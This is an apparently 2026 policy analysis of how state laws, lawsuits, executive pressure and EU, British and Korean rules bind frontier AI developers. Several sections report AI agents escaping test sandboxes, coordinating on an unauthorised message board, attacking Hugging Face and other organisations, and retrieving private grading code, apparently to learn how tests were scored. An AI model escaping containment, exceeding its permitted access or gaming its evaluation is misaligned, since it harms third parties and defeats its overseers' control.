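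The wording of a question can raise support considerably. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow and heavily regulated development, and that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved their systems safe. "Until safety is proven" is a reassuring phrase, and a question that mentioned delayed medicines or Chinese competition might have had a different answer. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told people about experts' fears, and about the experts who disagreed, before asking for their views. Its method helps show what voters might think after a debate, whereas the Pennsylvania question measures what they think now. "Too little" is also vague, because it can come from someone who wants a licence for every frontier model or from someone who wants chatbots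 kept away from children.

Few people choose a candidate because of AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people, in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A senator can therefore vote against a popular AI bill without losing many supporters, as long as those supporters care more about prices or immigration. The few companies affected by the bill care about it a great deal and will remember the vote, so a small industry can block a rule that two thirds of the public favour.

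Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, and answers split less along party lines on AI regulation than on any other issue. In the same survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure, which offers some support for a national law.

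That could change if campaigns make AI a partisan issue. In the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican lost, but voters who hear this message often enough may start to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause. That would make it harder for a bill to get 60 votes in the Senate.

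### An unusual coalition

The people who want AI rules have little else in common. They include researchers who fear that AI could escape human control, unions worried about jobs, parents worried about chatbots, and politicians on the left and right who distrust large technology companies. These politicians include Sanders on the left and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn on the right. Hawley joined a Democrat in 2025 to propose mandatory federal testing of advanced AI. Blackburn abandoned a compromise on that year's moratorium because she feared it would still leave children and musicians unprotected, and her decision helped defeat the moratorium.

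Such a mixed group is good at blocking proposals. A ban on state AI laws threatened rules on child safety, hiring and frontier safety, so every member had a reason to oppose it. Passing a law is harder because the members have to agree on what it should do. A union may care far more about layoffs than about a model's ability to design a virus. In the September poll, Democrats and Republicans closely agreed on human control and protecting workers, but were much further apart on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Sanders wants a pause, while Anthropic, which funds part of the campaign for safeguards, opposes stopping development.

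Members of the coalition also back different candidates. Public First helped Pete Ricketts in his Nebraska primary, although his opponent in November was Dan Osborn, an independent who had led a strike at a cereal factory. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. Public First works with both parties because it needs Republican votes in the Senate. An activist group that isn't seeking those votes can oppose the candidate it dislikes.

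A frontier safety bill can leave most of these differences unaddressed. The narrower July text of the FRONTIER Act gave child-safety and labour groups less reason to oppose it than the June draft had, but also little reason to campaign for it. Congress could satisfy many of these people with a law on chatbots for children or on data centres' electricity costs, which would reduce the pressure on frontier developers.

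### How accidents open the way for laws

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress can neglect a subject for years and then legislate within months. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three separate streams: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows often close quickly, so a proposal has to be ready when one opens.

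A disaster can create a chance to change policy by making a problem hard to ignore. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined such "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and known to the public and officials at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more effect on policy where organised groups were ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers worked on earthquakes and pressed for safer buildings. There was much less of a community around hurricanes, and Congress tended to talk about relief for the victims.

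The *Exxon Valdez* accident is an encouraging example for supporters of AI rules. When the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override state law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act let states keep stricter liability rules and required new tankers to have double hulls, which the industry had long resisted. This counts against the passage claim, at least after a disaster with widely televised pictures of dying seabirds.

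### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest AI equivalent so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents when some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face. In August, an investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI, which called the break-in a "warning shot", said five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

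This incident was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But nobody died, few voters have heard of Hugging Face, and a software company's servers give television little to show. An Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning in September had even less of what Birkland looked for, because a warning describes harm that hasn't happened. Such a warning can still persuade officials who already suspect that companies are hiding something.

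Most people were already worried about AI, and opinion polls show no surge of alarm after the break-in and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, a survey from 17–23 February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The other poll, taken in late September after both events, found 64%. The two are not exactly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, but a large change would probably have been visible.

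Lawmakers reacted more than the public did, but it is hard to tell what they were reacting to. The break-in cannot explain the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors had published their first draft before it happened. The senators' debate over a duty of care, the resignation, Amodei's essay and the White House accord all came in September, so their effects can't be separated. Accidents are more clearly linked to the October letter, in which senior House Democrats asked about them directly. California later sued OpenAI over the attack, and the outline of the SAFE AI Act followed in November. Congress had still passed nothing by early December.

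Five months is too short to call this a failure. The Oil Pollution Act took nearly seventeen months to pass, even though Congress had years of earlier bills to work from. An AI law on the same schedule would pass in December 2027.

### Why alarm fades, and what keeps it going

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. People discover a problem, become alarmed and expect a quick solution. They then learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to pay, and their interest declines as news coverage shifts to other issues. Opponents of a law can often ask for more study after an accident and wait for interest to decline, without having to win the argument.

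Voluntary action can speed up the decline. Within three months of the break-in, the White House accord gave worried members of Congress a response they could cite. A company can also make a general rule seem unnecessary by fixing the particular fault behind an accident. When the current bills lapse in January, their supporters may need a new reason to act quickly.

Alarm lasts longer when accidents repeat. OpenAI's agents escaped from another sandbox in September, and a second escape is harder to treat as bad luck. Alarm also lasts longer when someone has a continuing interest in the problem, as the nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island.

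Kingdon's other two streams look more favourable than they did in July. Several detailed bills exist, and from January Democratic committee chairs can hold a hearing after each new accident. A law requiring developers to report every serious escape or theft would also help, because Birkland's focusing events are rare by definition and the reports would regularly bring smaller ones to Congress's attention.

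## Can US states or the executive branch bind developers without Congress?

A single large state can bind nearly every American frontier developer, because they all do business there. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher that covers insurance and risk. A developer could avoid the act only by withholding its models from every customer in the state, including Wall Street's banks. California has even more leverage, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Developers also sell the same model across the country, so one state's testing rules affect people in other states.

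The executive branch can't write statutes, but it can apply existing ones in new ways. In June 2026, it used a single letter to take Anthropic's two most capable models off the market.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new one, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the office the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

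New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The table compares both laws with SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

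| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audits, no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement for large developers |
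| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million against a developer that spent $1 billion on computation to train a model. SB 53 allows $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. A fine that small is unlikely to deter anyone, although a public lawsuit by the state might.

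The biggest difference between the two laws is who can change them. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office could tighten some requirements without a new vote in the legislature. It can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a developer might not have to meet separate state and federal standards. The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is fairly weak, at least for these two laws.

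Outsiders can't easily judge how well developers have complied with SB 53 because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. The exemption may make companies more candid with officials, but voters and rival developers can't see what the companies report.

### How the bills became lighter

In August 2024, SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened the bill by dropping a proposed state regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue companies before any harm had occurred. Several of the changes followed Anthropic's suggestions, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, but both chambers passed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost when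 smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The law omits two requirements from earlier proposals, a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic supported the bill while it was in the Assembly, and the California Assembly analysis names no other frontier developer as a supporter. The analysis lists two business groups as opposed and three more, including the technology trade group CCIA, as opposed unless the bill was amended. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

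New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the original would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced a test based on training costs with the $500 million revenue test described in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

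In both states, the duties to publish and report survived, but those that would have let someone outside the company judge a model, or stop its release, were dropped. This supports a modest version of the claim about passage. Developers' opposition did not prevent a broad law, and SB 53 passed with only one developer openly supporting it. But opponents did well once a bill depended on a single governor, and most large developers could follow the laws that passed without changing much. Newsom and Hochul may also have agreed with some of the objections, so not every change can be credited to the industry.

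### Can Washington strike these laws down?

The task force that President Trump ordered in December 2025 can't block a state AI law quickly. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department must first refer the law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a judge must agree to block the law.

In its best-known case, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit to stop a Colorado statute meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating, for example in hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the department joined two weeks later. It argued that the statute itself compels discrimination and so violates the constitutional right to equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an official who accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".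 SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't regulate how developers treat different groups of people, so this argument would be of little use against them.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the case may start a wider effort to override state laws in court, now that attempts in Congress have failed. The government will have difficulty winning on its other main theory, that a state may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Developers might do better with a free speech argument. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they dealt with content such as hate speech. A safety framework is more like a technical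 disclosure than an opinion about hate speech, but SB 53 consists largely of duties to publish.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also sue developers under laws that don't mention AI. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had hidden ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

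Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares. Lawyers have also brought public nuisance claims against polluters and opioid makers.

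The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the penalties would total about $265,000. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, they would total $5 billion for a million customers. The court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require better isolation and monitoring of AI agents, which SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

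OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The order California wants would indeed bind only OpenAI. But if the court decides that running dangerous agents without adequate containment is a public nuisance, every developer in California will have reason to fear a similar suit. A liability ruling can therefore influence far more companies than it binds, though only after something has gone wrong, and perhaps after years of appeals.

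In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). If they won, the order would bind most of the leading American developers together. Several of those companies say they need that before they can slow down. The suit looks like a long shot because judges are usually reluctant to halt an entire industry over harm that has not happened yet.

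### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide when a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part.

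Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could compel a developer. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

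The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak used to find only minor software flaws, which other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without one. It argued that if the government applied this standard for recalling models to everyone, nearly all new releases would stop.

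The letter relied on a 2018 export control law, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why its legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department had previously controlled at most model weights, not models themselves. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. If the court dismisses the case because the controls have ended, their legality will remain unsettled.

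On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. On 30 June, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. About 20 partners got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

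### Is this a licensing system?

In October, Adam Conner (2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had given his reasons in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, titled *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, no single step amounted to licensing, but together they did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and would treat a request as an order. The law firm Spencer Fane likewise called the voluntary framework coercive in practice, since breaking export controls can be a crime.

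The White House rejects this. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). OpenAI had also been showing GPT-5.6 to the government since about late May, before the letter to Anthropic, so fear can't explain all of its cooperation.

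Conner's description still fits the events of June and July better than the official one. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, changed its plan because officials asked, and said publicly that it didn't want the process to become "the long-term default". A company free to refuse would probably have launched the model as planned. It is harder to say whether the description fits now, because the administration finished its framework in early August but has not published it, and Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Morning Dispatch reports that the companies taking part include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

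An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because applicants can usually read the criteria, see that their competitors face the same ones, and appeal a refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar point on the public's behalf in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

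Conner accepts that Commerce may have had legitimate reasons to act against Anthropic, and that a president may need power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. He objects to a president having that power without disclosure, courts or Congress to check it. An administration could, for example, hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

### Which route binds developers better

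| | State safety laws | Liability suits | Executive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every frontier developer that operates in the state | The companies that someone sues | The companies officials choose, plus volunteers |
| Equal treatment | Same duties for developers of similar size | Depends on who has an accident and who sues | Officials can treat similar models differently |
| Legal footing | Ordinary legislation, though companies may challenge it | Established law applied to new facts | A new and disputed reading of export law |
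| Durability | Lasts until the state repeals it, or Congress or a court overrides it | Lasts as long as the court's order | Lasts until officials change their minds |

State laws do better on every row of the table, but they require much less of developers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have let an official stop the release of a dangerous model, which the Commerce Department did in an evening. That speed would matter a great deal if a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, because a state attorney general would need longer than that just to draft a complaint.

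Executive pressure also affected Anthropic more than OpenAI, although the two were treated similarly. For 19 days, Anthropic lost products it was already selling, while OpenAI waited 13 days to sell a new one widely. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market throughout, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply chain risk in February. Mayer Brown adds that the letter reportedly followed another American company's warning to senior officials. This does not prove favouritism, but Anthropic could not rule it out because there were no public criteria.

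### Does pressure on single firms satisfy developers?

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that managing AI's risks would take some "actions taken by governments that bind everyone" (quoted in Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). The June letter bound only Anthropic. The company obeyed but did not accept the decision, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

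Case-by-case pressure could reassure a developer that wants its rivals bound, if the developer were confident that officials would treat each rival the same way. OpenAI's limited launch two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal is some evidence that they might. But a developer can't see what officials ask of other companies, or whether those companies agree. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". A company already on bad terms with the administration has little reason to find that reassuring.

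The pressure may nevertheless make developers more willing to accept a statute. By late June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Suppose a developer's best model earns $50 million a day, and the developer sees a 10% chance each year that officials will block it for 19 days, for an expected loss of $95 million a year. A law requiring audits that cost $20 million a year would be worth accepting if it cut that chance by more than about two percentage points, even if it bound no other company. The willingness claim leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a developer can do as it likes when no law binds it.

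The same fear can make a developer want a law that officials would find hard to use. Within four months of the June letter, Anthropic's staff were showing Congress the leaked draft bill, which would require a court order.

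## How far have Europe and other governments got in binding the same companies?

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that puts a frontier model on the European market of about 450 million people. Its duties for these companies began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers on both sides of the Atlantic lobbied to weaken the law, and Meta rejected the official code for complying with it. The Act is therefore the clearest test outside the United States of the claim about when broad regulation can pass.

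### What the Act requires

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. At the recent growth rate of training runs, a developer at the frontier crosses the European threshold about twenty months before the Californian one. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model is less dangerous than the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users. This power is one answer to Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

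All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models against theft. These risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

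The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and restrict the model's sale, though the developer doesn't need a licence to release it. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. If it earned a fifth of that revenue in Europe, losing the market would cost it $4 billion a year. The power to take a model off sale is therefore a bigger threat than the fine, but using it would also hurt every European business that relied on the model.

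### How the law passed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as software that screens job applicants. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. Legislators were still amending the proposal, so the European Parliament could add duties for the models themselves.

In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's proposed AI Act, and within days said it had no plans to. European companies posed a more serious threat to the rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied for lighter ones, and that November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on models. They proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Blocking a law in the Council, where national governments vote, takes at least four countries with more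 than 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one ally. In December they accepted a compromise that kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### The code of practice, and what refusing it costs

The Act does not specify how thoroughly a developer must test a model or how many days it has to report an accident. Independent experts filled in such details in a code of practice published in July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups contributed, according to the Commission's release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risks, gives the Commission a report on each new model, and normally brings in outside evaluators. The developer has five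 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company can show it complies with the AI Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by another method. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought the Act's rules for models in 2023. None of the main Chinese developers is on the Commission's list of signatories.

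xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said other parts would badly harm innovation, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). So for xAI, at least, safety rules were easier to accept than rules about training data. This may be because safety rules resembled what frontier developers had already promised to do, while copyright claims could cost them a great deal of money.

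Meta did not sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in Europe, writes that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When the code took effect, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta therefore faces more questions and legal risk, but it can still argue that the Act requires less than the code does.

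Meta cannot avoid the frontier duties by publishing its model's weights. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude. A genuinely open model is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), but the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If Muse Wonder took more than 10^25 operations to train, which seems very likely for a model that strong, Meta owes the full set of duties.

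### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the rules on models during their first year, and companies neglected some of them. Many published only a thin summary of their training data, or none. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright. They also asked some of the most advanced developers how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second request and then a fine.

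The summer's break-ins are a harder test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies briefed the Commission in July, according to Foo (2026). The Commission asked them for more detail in October, and then asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

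The companies may have a good defence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such failures. The defence would be weaker if the escaped agents ran on a model that was already on sale. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future ones.

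This is a serious gap in the law's coverage, because a rule can bind every developer and still miss the most dangerous part of their work. A swarm of agents like those Amodei fears could escape from a model that no customer has ever used, and an AI that helps build its successor does so inside the company. SB 53 at least covers this work by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use.

The AI Office is also small. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, or six for each of the main American developers. The Commission has since been expanding the office, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. But several advocacy groups complained in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able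 to check claims about computing use and test results.

### Who wanted the rules delayed

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European business back. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, and legislators agreed in 2026. The rules will now start in December 2027 for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

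The duties on frontier models survived, most likely because they mostly burden a few American companies, whereas the high-risk rules burden thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. National governments were also not ready for the high-risk rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the main contact for supervising the market, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The frontier rules don't depend on national governments, because the AI Office enforces them.

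Concern about competitiveness has slowed implementation of the EU AI Act, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow. Governments can therefore reason as the willingness claim says developers do. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

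### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed foreign rules on American technology companies since it took office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code of practice. The Commission published the code anyway, and Bertuzzi reports that the US government then accused it of forcing American companies to sign.

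In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies, and to restrict chip exports to them. Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from Nvidia, so a chip restriction would hurt the companies it hopes will compete with OpenAI. In December, the US trade representative listed European firms that could face fees or restrictions in return, including Mistral.

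Such threats can work. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But the threats have mostly concerned taxes and rules for online platforms, and they did not stop the code or the start of enforcement. The first large fine on an American developer would be a much harder test of Europe's resolve. The Commission may already be moving more cautiously because of American pressure, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its caution comes from that pressure and how much from a shortage of staff.

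### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise that July but did not introduce a bill. In early 2025 it reportedly delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. That summer ministers postponed it again, by at least a year, to prepare a larger bill that would also cover copyright. No frontier law has followed, although Burnham now wants a global pact.

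The British government has a large enough majority in the House of Commons to pass a frontier AI bill, but it had reasons to hesitate. In September 2025 it signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. Washington suspended the agreement three months later over wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital companies. Introducing the bill would also have put the promised investment at risk.

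Britain also has less power over developers than the US or the EU. Ritchie and colleagues note that it lacks the US government's direct influence over the industry and the EU's ability to shape markets. An American developer could more easily withhold a model from Britain's 69 million people than from the EU's 450 million. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company could move some of the research elsewhere.

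Britain has relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop its products from helping people make biological weapons, and that the company had fixed some of them. Those fixes protected users everywhere. But the institute can't stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

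### South Korea's light law

South Korea's parliament passed its framework law on AI almost unanimously in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centres, training and start-ups, which helps explain why it met so little resistance. The law also requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

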